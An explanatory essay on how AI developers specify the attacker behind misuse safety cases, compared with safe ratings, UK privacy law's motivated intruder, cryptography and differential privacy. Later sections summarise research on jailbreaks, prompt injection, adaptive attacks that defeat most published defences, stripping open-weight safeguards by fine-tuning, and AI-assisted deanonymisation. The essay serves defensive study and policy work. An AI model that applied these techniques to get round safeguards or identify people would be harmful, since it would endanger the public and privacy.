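# Choosing the reference adversary in AI threat models and safety cases

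## What a reference adversary is and what depends on it

A reference adversary is the attacker against whom someone makes and tests a safety claim, described by skill, resources, time, access and aim. Safety claims about bank vaults and encryption products depend on one, whether or not anybody has written it down. So do claims about the AI models that companies now test before release for their ability to help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks. When a developer concludes from such tests that a model is safe, the conclusion covers only some of the people who might misuse or steal the model.

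### Safes and burglars

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, classifies burglary-resistant safes by the kind of attack they are tested against. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) lists the classes from TL-15 up to TXTL-60X6. TL means that the testers attacked with tools, TR adds a cutting torch, TX adds both a torch and explosives, and X6 means that they attacked the body of the safe as well as the door. The number of minutes follows the hyphen, and according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, only time when a tool is touching the safe counts. A TL-30 safe is therefore secure against a person with tools and half an hour of working time, but its class gives the owner no assurance about a person with a torch.

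Until 2016 UL tested gun safes against a single attacker with common hand tools and five minutes. *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (UL Solutions, 2017) describes the three levels now in use. At the first, one technician works for five minutes with drills, screwdrivers and hammers. At the second, two technicians work for ten minutes with picks and carbide drills, and the safe fails if they make a hole of six square inches. At the third, two technicians have the same ten minutes but harsher tools, and the safe fails if they make a hole of two square inches. *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a cabinet for controlled drugs to resist surreptitious entry for 30 man-minutes, forced entry for 10 man-minutes, lock manipulation for 20 man-hours and radiological techniques for 20 man-hours.

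The same safe can be strong against one burglar and weak against another. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, points out that most commercial safes have locks that are unrated or in UL's Group 2. Someone who has learned to work out a combination by manipulating the dial can often open a Group 2 lock without leaving a mark, however much steel surrounds it, while people without that skill can't. A Group 1 lock should hold off an expert for at least twenty hours. Descriptions of attackers also go out of date. Anderson, in the *Locks and Alarms* chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, notes that certifiers rate the typical bank vault to resist attack for ten minutes, but a fire crew with a modern angle grinder gets through in two.

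Anderson thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a device is secure without adding "secure against whom and in what environment?" There is no standard burglar, so the chapter borrows four examples from a US Army expert. Derek is a 19-year-old addict looking for something to sell. Charlie is an experienced thief with seven convictions. Bruno steals art and knows how to tamper with alarms. Abdurrahman leads a dozen agents, most with military training, and their government provides PhD-grade technical support. Designers of banks and computer rooms mostly plan for Bruno. Anderson grants that many terrorists are barely at Charlie's level, but thinks it imprudent to design a nuclear power station on that assumption. People choosing a reference adversary for AI must also weigh the likely attacker against the worst one.

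### The basic terms

A threat model describes who might cause which harm, by what route and with what means. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, advises developers to record for each threat the attacker, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and the model's relevance to each task. Its reason is that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives, resources and constraints and on society's defences, as well as on the model.

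The baseline is whatever the attacker could use without the model, such as internet search or older models. Uplift is how much more the attacker achieves with the model than with the baseline. For an attacker *a* and a given harm, one can write:

uplift(*a*) = P(*a* causes the harm with the model) − P(*a* causes the harm with the baseline alone)

Both terms on the right depend on *a*. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the attacker's resources as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. A state or a trained expert starts with many rungs in place, and a novice with few. AI can add rungs of knowledge and planning, but not centrifuges or fissile material. The same model can therefore pose very different risks depending on whether the attacker is a novice, an expert, a well-equipped organisation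 or a state.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its methods, places it at the point where an actor who has the model could do severe harm much more easily than with existing tools. A threshold is therefore incomplete until both the actor and the baseline are specified. Even naming the actor leaves other choices open. The paper gives the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to do harm by helping them build a bioweapon, and notes that someone still has to quantify "meaningfully" and decide which weapons count.

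Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability, for example by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen material). A model may fail a test only because the testers did too little of this. Shah and colleagues cite work in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. They again use the attacker as the standard, so testers should do as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would. They also admit that nobody has settled where to stop, since further improvement is always possible.

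A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The idea comes from older engineering fields. Shah and colleagues take their wording from a British defence standard, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". If people may deliberately abuse the system, they are part of that environment.

Suppose "the model is safe" means that uplift(*a*) is below some tolerable figure. Until *a* is specified, the sentence is neither true nor false, just as "*x* is less than 5" is neither until *x* has a value. The claim is very demanding if *a* is anyone at all. It may be false in that case but true of the same model if *a* is a person with no training and a month to spare.

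### What a full description of the attacker fixes

A usable description of a reference adversary has to specify at least nine things. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) covers similar ground with six attributes. Several of the examples below come from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a complete safety argument for a hypothetical AI assistant.

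- Aim. A criminal group and a state might put the same automated search for software flaws to different uses, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute counts these as distinct threats.
- Skill with AI. This includes jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse, and also fine-tuning and connecting the model to other software.
- Knowledge of the field, whether biology, chemistry or network intrusion. It varies independently of skill with AI: a good virologist may be a poor jailbreaker.
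- People. UL's gun-safe levels already differ in whether one technician or two carry out the attack.
- Equipment, from hand tools to a working laboratory.
- Money. Clymer and colleagues give their novice less than $30,000. Their developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice might conceivably spend, so the attacker's budget also sets a line in the defender's.
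- Time. In the same safety case, an effort counts as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.
- Access. An attacker may have a public chat window, a developer account, a job inside the company, or a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- Willingness to break the law. Testers find this one hard to copy. An attacker may open new accounts by illegal means after a ban, and Clymer and colleagues suggest expert judgement to account for what the testers may not lawfully try.

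Developers seldom fill in the whole list. Zhang finds that pre-release work on misuse risk routinely makes assumptions about attackers that are unstated, inconsistent or unsupported by empirical evidence.

### Where the attacker enters a misuse safety case

An argument that a model is safe against misuse can rest on three claims that depend on who the attacker is: that the model cannot help them enough, that the safeguards hold against them, and that they cannot steal the weights.

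Researchers call the claim about help an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) states it as the claim that the system is not capable of some harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". That wording doesn't mention an attacker, but choosing the tests requires assuming one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system's deployment, and who worries that it could enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official then narrows the worry to developers who already work at the power company or the waterworks. The tests no longer need to cover general programming skill, which these people already have, basic knowledge of the plant, or scouting the target from outside. They still need to cover the ability to move from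 machine to machine inside the network while still running malicious code, and the dangerous level is doing so without being detected by standard security products. If the official had worried about outsiders instead, the tests would also have covered scouting, and a model good at scouting but poor at the rest would have looked more dangerous.

Once a model can help with an attack, the safety case depends mainly on its safeguards, such as refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. Clymer and colleagues are the most explicit about how to assess these. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests. A red team, people whom the developer pays to attack the system, then tries to get answers, and the developer plots each member's number of successful requests against the hours they spent evading safeguards. The developer also estimates how a novice's chance of success grows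 with time, and how much time novices are willing to spend. Jailbreaking makes an attack take longer, so some would-be attackers give up. The developer compares the resulting risk with the risk if it had not released the assistant, and the difference must stay below a threshold.

This argument depends on the novice in several places. Red-team members must be more competent on average than individual novices and competitively resourced, or the plotted hours mean little. A more important premise, near the top of the argument, is that the assistant can pose risks of this kind only by helping novices along one particular pathway. The red-team results do not support that premise. If the assistant also helps trained biologists, the argument fails even if refusals stop every novice.

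Matching a red team to an attacker is difficult. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's and to make up any shortfall, for instance by giving the team extra access to the model or splitting a hard task into pieces. Shah and colleagues suggest telling the team exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening them, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. Both approaches require some idea of who the attacker is. Yet *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls it only "valuable" for developers to include the attackers they have in mind when they state what their safeguards must achieve.

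Theft is the last part of the argument, but it can invalidate the rest, because whoever holds the weights can often remove a model's trained refusals by fine-tuning and can run the model where no one monitors it. The thief may not be the attacker assumed elsewhere in the argument. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to assess separately the motives and sophistication of those who might gain unauthorised access, including employees who work with an outside attacker, and the UK principles exclude model theft from their scope. A safety case might therefore assume that a lone novice misuses the model through its chat interface and that a foreign intelligence service tries to steal the weights. These assumptions are linked, because a thief who publishes the weights gives the novice an unguarded model. Theft is not a concern for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Zhang stresses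 that no one can recall such a release and that attackers can remove the safeguards, so the argument depends almost entirely on what the model can do for them.

Assuming a stronger attacker makes some parts of the argument harder to defend, but not all. Safeguards that stop an expert will ordinarily stop a beginner, and a data centre that keeps out an intelligence service will keep out a lone hacker. But uplift does not necessarily increase with the attacker's skill. A state laboratory may gain nothing from a model because its staff already know everything the model could tell them, while a graduate student gains a great deal.

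### Ways of filling the blank

Several kinds of reference adversary are in use. UK privacy guidance uses the "motivated intruder", a determined and reasonably competent person with no specialist skills. Much of computer security assumes the strongest attacker, on the reasoning that whatever withstands that attacker withstands everyone else. Security standards rank attackers in tiers. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, scores attack potential, and the research organisation RAND defines five classes of operation against model weights. Biology uplift studies recruit participants to stand in for a class of attacker and measure how far they get with and without a model. A developer can also use a weighted population, estimating how many attackers of each kind exist, how likely each is to try and to succeed, and how much harm would follow, then adding up the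 results. Clymer and colleagues' calculation is a small version of this, in which every attacker is a novice and only their patience varies.

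## Privacy law's motivated intruder

Councils, hospitals and statistics offices often publish figures drawn from their records about people, or have to release such figures when someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. Data protection law limits what they can do with personal data but doesn't apply to anonymous information, so before release somebody has to decide whether a reader could work out whom the figures describe. The answer depends on who the reader is assumed to be, and UK regulators and tribunals have settled on a deliberately ordinary one, called the motivated intruder.

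### Means "reasonably likely to be used"

The legal test comes from Recital 26 of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law. A person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". Decision-makers must weigh objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on the test in March 2025. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* distinguishes what is reasonably likely from what is only "conceivably likely", and tells organisations that they needn't consider a purely hypothetical chance of identification.

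The best argument for setting hypothetical attackers aside is that otherwise almost nothing would be anonymous. Judge Jacobs explained the reasoning in the Upper Tribunal's *NHS Business Services Authority v Information Commissioner and Spivack* (2021). The reasoning goes back to *Breyer*, a 2016 case about whether website visitors' internet addresses were personal data. The Advocate General, who advised the EU's Court of Justice, pointed out that one can always imagine a third party, however inaccessible, who holds the information needed to identify someone. The court held that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

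Excessive caution is also a problem, and the motivated intruder test entered UK guidance because of a case about it. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance asked the Department of Health for abortion statistics on certain categories of abnormality, and the department withheld every count below ten. The High Court ruled in 2011 that the detailed figures weren't personal data. Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013), in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, think it was decisive that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the women. The ICO cited the case when it recommended the test in 2012.

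A tribunal took a similar view in 2016, when it ordered the release of data from the PACE clinical trial. According to Stevens & Bolton's *Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered*, the tribunal thought it "neither sensible nor realistic" to assume the absolute worst about disclosure in every case. Queen Mary University of London, which had wanted to keep access to the data controlled and confidential, reported that the tribunal decided by a 2:1 majority.

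### From the 2012 code to the 2025 guidance

The ICO first described the intruder in a code of practice in November 2012. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft code placed the intruder's ability above that of a "relatively inexpert" member of the public and below that of someone with specialist expertise, analytical power or prior knowledge. Judge Markus quoted the final wording in the Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner v Miller* (2018). The 2025 guidance differs significantly from that wording.

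| The intruder's | 2012 code | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Sources | The internet, libraries and all public documents | "Appropriate resources", such as the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots |
| Enquiries | Asks people who may know more, and advertises for informants | The same |
| Specialist skill and equipment | None | Possible, depending on the value of the data |
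| Crime | None | Possible, depending on the value of the data |
| Prior knowledge | None at the start, with separate advice on relatives and colleagues | Organisations should consider the intruder's relationship to the person and background knowledge |

Lawyers still often describe the intruder in the 2012 terms. 5 Essex Chambers' *De-anonymisation* (2021) describes someone with the ordinary tools of daily life and no special hacking skill or "penchant for burglary". In its 2025 guidance, the ICO doesn't repeat that exclusion and warns that an intruder who values the data enough "may well use specialist knowledge or equipment or resort to criminal acts". It tells organisations to consider stronger intruders for financial data, confidential files and other high-value material, and to ask whether possible intruders such as investigative journalists, stalkers, estranged partners and industrial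 spies would use specialist resources.

The person without special skills is now only the default intruder. The ICO calls the test "a good starting point", and an organisation that goes no further when releasing bank records hasn't followed the guidance. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because Parliament changed the law in June 2025.

### Eighteen intruders and a census

An organisation can run an intruder test with its own staff, hired outsiders, or both. The ICO wants testers who understand the anonymisation technique and the other data an intruder might use. It suggests bringing in specialists for complex datasets.

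Tudor and colleagues ran a test at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) before it published the 2011 census. Some of the planned tables covered areas as small as 40 households and 100 people, and many cells would contain a count of one. The ONS protected them by record swapping, which pairs similar households in different places and exchanges their locations. A reader who finds one widowed man of 85 in a table can't be sure that he lives in that area. The official standard was "sufficient uncertainty", which the researchers took to mean, at a minimum, that most claims to have identified someone should be wrong.

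The researchers recruited eighteen intruders, all ONS staff except for one contractor, because anyone who saw unpublished census data needed security clearance. Each intruder picked an area and received a 20-minute briefing, a guide to finding people online and a selection from 89 tables that the researchers thought especially risky. One laptop held the tables and another had unrestricted internet access. The intruders could spend up to £50 on people-search websites. They worked for about three and a half hours, writing down whom they had found, in which cell, and how confident they were. The researchers then checked each claim against the scanned census form.

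The intruders made more than 50 claims, of which about 45% were correct. Their confidence only roughly predicted accuracy. They were correct in 38% of claims made with 40–59% confidence, 67% of those made with 60–79%, and 47% of those made with 80–100%. They were correct in 61% of claims about themselves or their families and 36% of claims about neighbours. All but one of the claims concerned people the intruder said they knew. Only one claim came from linking internet data to a table, and it was wrong.

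Against an intruder who starts with no prior knowledge, this is a very good result. It is less reassuring against someone who already knows the person, such as a sister, although very few of the intruders learned anything new about the people they found. Two-thirds of the claims in one confidence band were correct, when the standard is that most claims should fail, but there were too few claims to conclude much from this. The testers knew more about census data than most people do, and they had less reason to persist than a stalker. Tudor and colleagues list motivation and the short sessions among the limitations of the exercise. The ICO nonetheless endorsed it as proof that the risk was manageable.

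For the 2021 census, the ONS let users build their own tables, so an intruder could compare many slightly different tables to expose one person. Besides swapping 7–10% of households, the ONS therefore made small random changes to about 14% of the counts in a typical dataset and set automatic rules against very sparse tables. It keeps some details of the swapping secret because they might help intruders. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the intruder already knows, doesn't require this secrecy.

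### How tribunals apply the test

The ICO's guidance doesn't bind tribunals, and Judge Jacobs declined to consider it in *Spivack*. But judges use a similar hypothetical intruder. Jacobs wrote of a "motivated inquirer", and Scotland's Court of Session proposed an investigative journalist as the standard.

*Spivack* began with a request for a list of pharmacies that had dispensed stiripentol, an epilepsy drug for children, with the quantities for each month. The NHS authority withheld a pharmacy's name and location wherever the pharmacy had supplied fewer than five items. A statistician working for the authority showed how someone could combine the figures with other sources to find likely matches with real children, but accepted that each match might have another explanation. That admission defeated the authority's case, because the Upper Tribunal held that the intruder must be able to identify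 an actual person, and that narrowing the search to a few candidates and guessing isn't enough. Judges consider likelihood when deciding which means the intruder would use, but whether those means identify anyone is a yes-or-no question.

Judges also ask whether the data would give anyone a motive to identify the people in it. *Miller* concerned old homelessness statistics with counts of five or fewer. The law firm Wiggin reports that Judge Markus found the chance of identification "so remote as to be negligible" and thought it "quite fantastical" that anyone would still care enough to try several years later. HoldtheFrontPage quotes her as adding that the data were not likely to attract people with investigative skills, such as journalists.

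An ordinary intruder can still identify people from released data. *McIntosh v (1) Information Commissioner (2) BBC*, a barristers' case note from 5RB, describes data about licensable premises at a few postcodes connected with the royal family. Each postcode had few such premises, and anyone can look up who lives at a postcode in the electoral roll, so a motivated person could identify the people involved.

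### Relatives, valuable data and permanent release

An intruder who starts with no prior knowledge is a poor model of someone who already knows the person in the data, such as an ex-husband. The ICO accepts that a relative may recognise an incident on a crime map, or that a colleague may realise whose sick leave an absence statistic reflects. But it expects an organisation to have a reasonable basis for thinking that somebody has such knowledge before treating it as a significant risk. It presumes that doctors and financial advisers, who owe a duty of confidentiality, are unlikely to be intruders unless something such as money might tempt them.

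Two decisions from June 2026 reached different results. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Diane Tracey White v The Information Commissioner* (2026), a woman asked exactly how many people from Carmarthenshire attended a respite care service in Aberystwyth. The public authority would say only "five or less". The tribunal required a "realistic, not merely theoretical" route to identification and agreed with the authority, because families and staff already knew the people involved and could use the exact number to identify someone by elimination.

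*James Coombs v The Information Commissioner* (First-tier Tribunal, 2026) dealt with the results of about 16,000 children who sat the Kent Test, an entrance exam for grammar schools. Coombs asked for every child's scores and date of birth, leaving out any birth date that fewer than five children shared. The council replied that 12,500 combinations of scores and birth date were unique. The Commissioner argued that a parent who knew another child's birthday and one of the scores might find that child's row and learn the other scores. Coombs cited an earlier ruling in which the intruder began without prior knowledge, and said that a child could be identified only if a family had chosen to share a score. The tribunal ordered the council to release the data, leaving out the birth dates Coombs had offered to exclude.

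The two outcomes are compatible, since a care service with a handful of users is very different from an exam with thousands of candidates. But it is hard to predict how much inside knowledge a tribunal will attribute to the intruder. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, had already warned in its *Response to the ICO consultation on the draft anonymisation code of practice* that non-experts would have to second-guess an intruder's motives, knowledge and expertise.

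It is sensible to assume a stronger intruder when the data are more valuable, but the value to an intruder can differ from the harm to the victim. The ICO gives the example of a supermarket customer who regularly buys products for a health condition. Nobody has an obvious motive to identify this person, yet exposure could cause great embarrassment, so the ICO tells the supermarket to protect against it. The campaign group Privacy International objected in *ICO publishes the Anonymisation Code of Practice* that the intruder "may well be someone" to whom the government gave or sold the data. The 2025 guidance partly meets this objection, because its intruder can be a person with permission to see the data.

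The harder problem is that, as the ICO acknowledges, data is almost impossible to retract after public release. The ICO therefore asks for a "very robust" approach to public releases and for periodic reviews. It describes a public authority that releases statistics about a programme's participants for three years and then refuses in the fourth. By then the programme has shrunk, a high-profile event has given people a motive to identify participants, and the press has published more information. The refusal protects the fourth year's participants, but anyone can still combine the first three years' figures with the new press reports. An organisation considers today's intruders, and perhaps those of the near future, when it decides whether to release data, but people can attack that data for decades.

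### The same data in different hands

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments, replacing names with codes and keeping the key, and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the board hadn't told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) upheld their complaint, a lower court annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

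The Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside in September 2025, but agreed that pseudonymised data aren't personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the pseudonyms really prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data aren't personal data for that recipient. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* summarises the test as looking at the means of identification that the recipient is reasonably likely to use. The ICO takes a similar approach in the UK under the heading "whose hands?".

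The board lost on a different point. Its duty to inform people of who would receive their data arose when it collected the comments, and the board could identify everyone at that point. The court therefore judged identifiability from the board's position, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone later. The same dataset had two reference holders, and the legal duty in question determined which one applied.

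### Language models and ordinary competence

For most of the test's history, the effort required to identify people protected them. Matching an anonymous text to a person took hours of reading and searching, and often expertise in the subject. Two experiments in early 2026 measured how much of that work a language model can now do.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to link interviews to the participants' publications. The AI developer Anthropic had published the interviews after redacting some details. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and a model with web search found the right publication for six of those 24. Some of the six were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes, and typing requests into consumer chatbots worked similarly well. Anthropic replied that participants had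 consented to the release of the raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a description of each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. A separate experiment matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and required 99% of the matches to be correct. The researchers' system found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. Matching the same person's accounts across Reddit film communities was much harder, and the system found 2.8%.

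Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying hard to hide, so they think their success rates may be too high for typical users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to those users better, because a careful attacker can abstain when unsure. Neither experiment involved tables protected by record swapping, so the ONS result is unaffected.

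The models mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but they made the work faster and cheaper. Under Recital 26, decision-makers should already weigh cost and time, and the ICO already lists AI chatbots among the intruder's obvious sources, so the wording of the test needs no amendment. But an organisation that once judged its interview transcripts safe because matching them would take an expert several days should reassess them, although it can do little about any risk it finds if it has already published them.

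Cheap search also weakens the argument from motive. An intruder needs a reason to choose a particular person if identification takes days, but can try everyone in the dataset if it costs a dollar or two. This probably wouldn't change the outcome in *Miller*, where the data were bare counts with little to match, but it matters a great deal for interviews, forum posts and medical notes. "Reasonably competent" is also much less of a limit once the intruder's software supplies the expertise, so an organisation now has to specify the intruder's tools as carefully as their skills.

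It is less clear how tribunals will treat matches that are right nine times out of ten. Under *Spivack*, an educated guess isn't identification. But an intruder can check a short list of candidates by hand, as Li did, and confirm some of the guesses.

### What carries over to AI misuse

AI developers could borrow much of the way UK regulators handle the motivated intruder. The description is public, so a campaigner or a company can argue that it is too weak or too strong for a particular release. Organisations must document and justify their decisions. The ICO lists events that should trigger a new assessment, including new attacks, new datasets and new recipients. Independent judges can overrule the regulator in either direction, and overruled it in *Coombs*. An AI developer could publish and justify its reference adversary, assume a more skilled and better-funded one for more dangerous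 capabilities, and reassess when better jailbreaks or tools appear.

The particular intruder that privacy law describes transfers much less well to AI threat models. Under *Breyer*, a means doesn't count if the law prohibits it, and the 2012 code ruled out burglary. Someone planning a biological attack has already decided to break the law, so a developer can't exclude illegal means.

The scale of harm differs even more. Identification can be terrible for a person in witness protection, but it usually harms only one person or a few, and society gets useful statistics in return for accepting a remote risk. Most statisticians would publish a table if there were a 1-in-10,000 chance that an intruder would identify somebody in it. The same chance that someone uses a model to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths, and a developer can't dismiss it just because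 the attacker is unusual.

Privacy and AI also differ in how evidence accumulates. In the abortion statistics case, the High Court noted that nobody had ever identified a patient from published figures of this kind. That was good evidence, because such releases had gone on for years and a failure would have been visible and limited. A developer with a new model has no comparable record and would learn of a mistake only from the attack itself.

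## The case for assuming the strongest attacker

UK privacy regulators assume an ordinary intruder by default and a stronger one when the data are valuable. Cryptographers instead assume from the start that the attacker knows how the system works, adapts to the defence and has ample computing power, and they call a system secure only if it withstands that attacker. Many researchers who study attacks on machine-learning models do the same. They do so mainly because guesses about what attackers can't do tend to become outdated, and because once one capable person finds a working attack, less capable people can copy it.

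### What the attacker may know and do

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, set out the first part of this view in an 1883 essay on military ciphers. He argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns exactly how it works, so the army has to protect only the key, a short secret that its users can change. He reasoned that equipment gets captured and clerks talk, and that an army can replace a key in minutes but needs much longer to replace a whole design. By this standard, the record swapping in the UK census is a little weak, because the statisticians keep some details of the method secret and could not change them for tables they had already published.

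Guesses about an attacker's computing power also go wrong. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with a 56-bit key. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine that could try every key would cost about $20 million, which a few governments could afford. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. Anyone who had kept old messages encrypted with the cipher could now hope to read them.

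In the early 1980s, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described the standard attacker on communication networks. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, alter, replay or forge any message. It is also a legitimate user, so other people willingly start conversations with it, but it can't break the encryption without the key. To check a protocol, an analyst works out every message the attacker could assemble from what has passed over the network, and looks for a sequence that reveals a secret or lets the attacker impersonate someone.

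Assuming the strongest attacker has exposed real mistakes. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that let two computers confirm each other's identity. They allowed for an intruder who could tamper with every message, but seem not to have considered a dishonest user. Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe showed that such a user could impersonate one person to another without breaking any encryption. An analyst who pictured attackers as outsiders would have had no reason to look for this attack.

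### Differential privacy

The motivated intruder test leaves tribunals to decide how much a relative or colleague already knows. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, removes that question. The publisher adds random noise to its figures, in an amount that limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the published figures, let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *S* be any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

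P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

A small ε means that the results hardly depend on any one person. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose that without someone's record, there is a 2% chance that the published figures would lead an insurer to raise that person's premium. With the record included, the chance is at most 2.21%.

To see why the attacker's knowledge doesn't matter, take an attacker who knows every record in the dataset except one, and wants to know whether the remaining person has a certain disease. The two possible datasets differ in one record, so the inequality applies to them. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the published result if the person has the disease, and that of the same result if not. This ratio is at most e^ε, so

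odds after publication ≤ e^ε × odds before publication

With ε at 0.1, an attacker who was 50% sure can become at most 52.5% sure, and one who was 10% sure can reach only 10.9%. With ε at 1, the limits are about 73% and 23%. The same rule applies whatever the starting odds, so the publisher doesn't need to know whether the attacker is a stranger or a relative. More computing power doesn't help the attacker either, because the rule limits how much information the published figures contain.

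The guarantee covers an attacker who sees the published results, but not one who steals the original records. It also doesn't stop anyone from learning that smoking causes cancer and drawing conclusions about a neighbour who smokes. Leakage adds up across releases, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 permit as much as one at ε = 1. A guarantee that assumes the strongest attacker can still be very weak if the publisher chooses a large ε. The US Census Bureau set a total of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting tables, a value at which the formal limit lets the odds rise more than 300-million-fold, although real attackers would probably gain far less.

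For each of these attackers, the designer states one limit and grants the attacker everything else. Kerckhoffs's enemy lacks the key, Dolev and Yao's attacker can't break the encryption, and an attacker on differentially private statistics can't see the raw data. One stated limit is easier to check than a long list of guesses about the attacker's skill, patience and money.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

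Nobody has a comparable proof for the safeguards on a large language model, so researchers have to test them by attacking them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in an email, file or web page to make a model that reads them act against its user. The defences' developers had mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks that used little compute and were not adapted to the defence.

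Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, adapting their attacks to each one and spending considerable resources on them. They used several automated methods and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the inventors of most of them had reported success rates near zero. Two defences that rely on more careful instructions to the model let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

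Tests of a defence called MELON bear directly on Kerckhoffs's principle. MELON was designed for attackers who don't know a hidden prompt it uses. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence still succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew the published design succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy helped, but much less than a defender would want, and an attacker can overcome it by reading the paper.

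Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. A defence tested on a small budget may score well only because the testers stopped early. The researchers accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, if breaking it would take more computing than current technology can deliver, but not if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. They take a single successful adaptive attack as proof that a defence isn't robust, but they don't conclude from a failed attack that it is.

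Their attackers had some advantages that a real one might lack. The automated search against the filters, for instance, received each filter's confidence score as feedback. Five hundred people also worked in parallel, which a lone attacker can't do, although a lone attacker can use a method that someone else has found and posted. The researchers concede that filters are useful for blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. This concession is significant for a safety case whose attacker is a novice, since a filter that experts beat nine times in ten might still stop most novices, at least until an expert shares the method.

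### Why open weights strengthen the case

A company that runs its own model can respond to a new attack by changing a filter or closing an account. A company that publishes the weights can't recall them, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can't guarantee that users will adopt its fixes either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can trivially switch off any filter outside the model. Inventors of safeguards inside the model often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but in other researchers' tests the best have held for only several hundred steps. Even if a safeguard withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat it.

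Attackers can also pass on their results. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguish four kinds of user:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools;
- skilled developers, who can do modest fine-tuning on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain a model fully and build software around it;
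- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing rival a developer's own.

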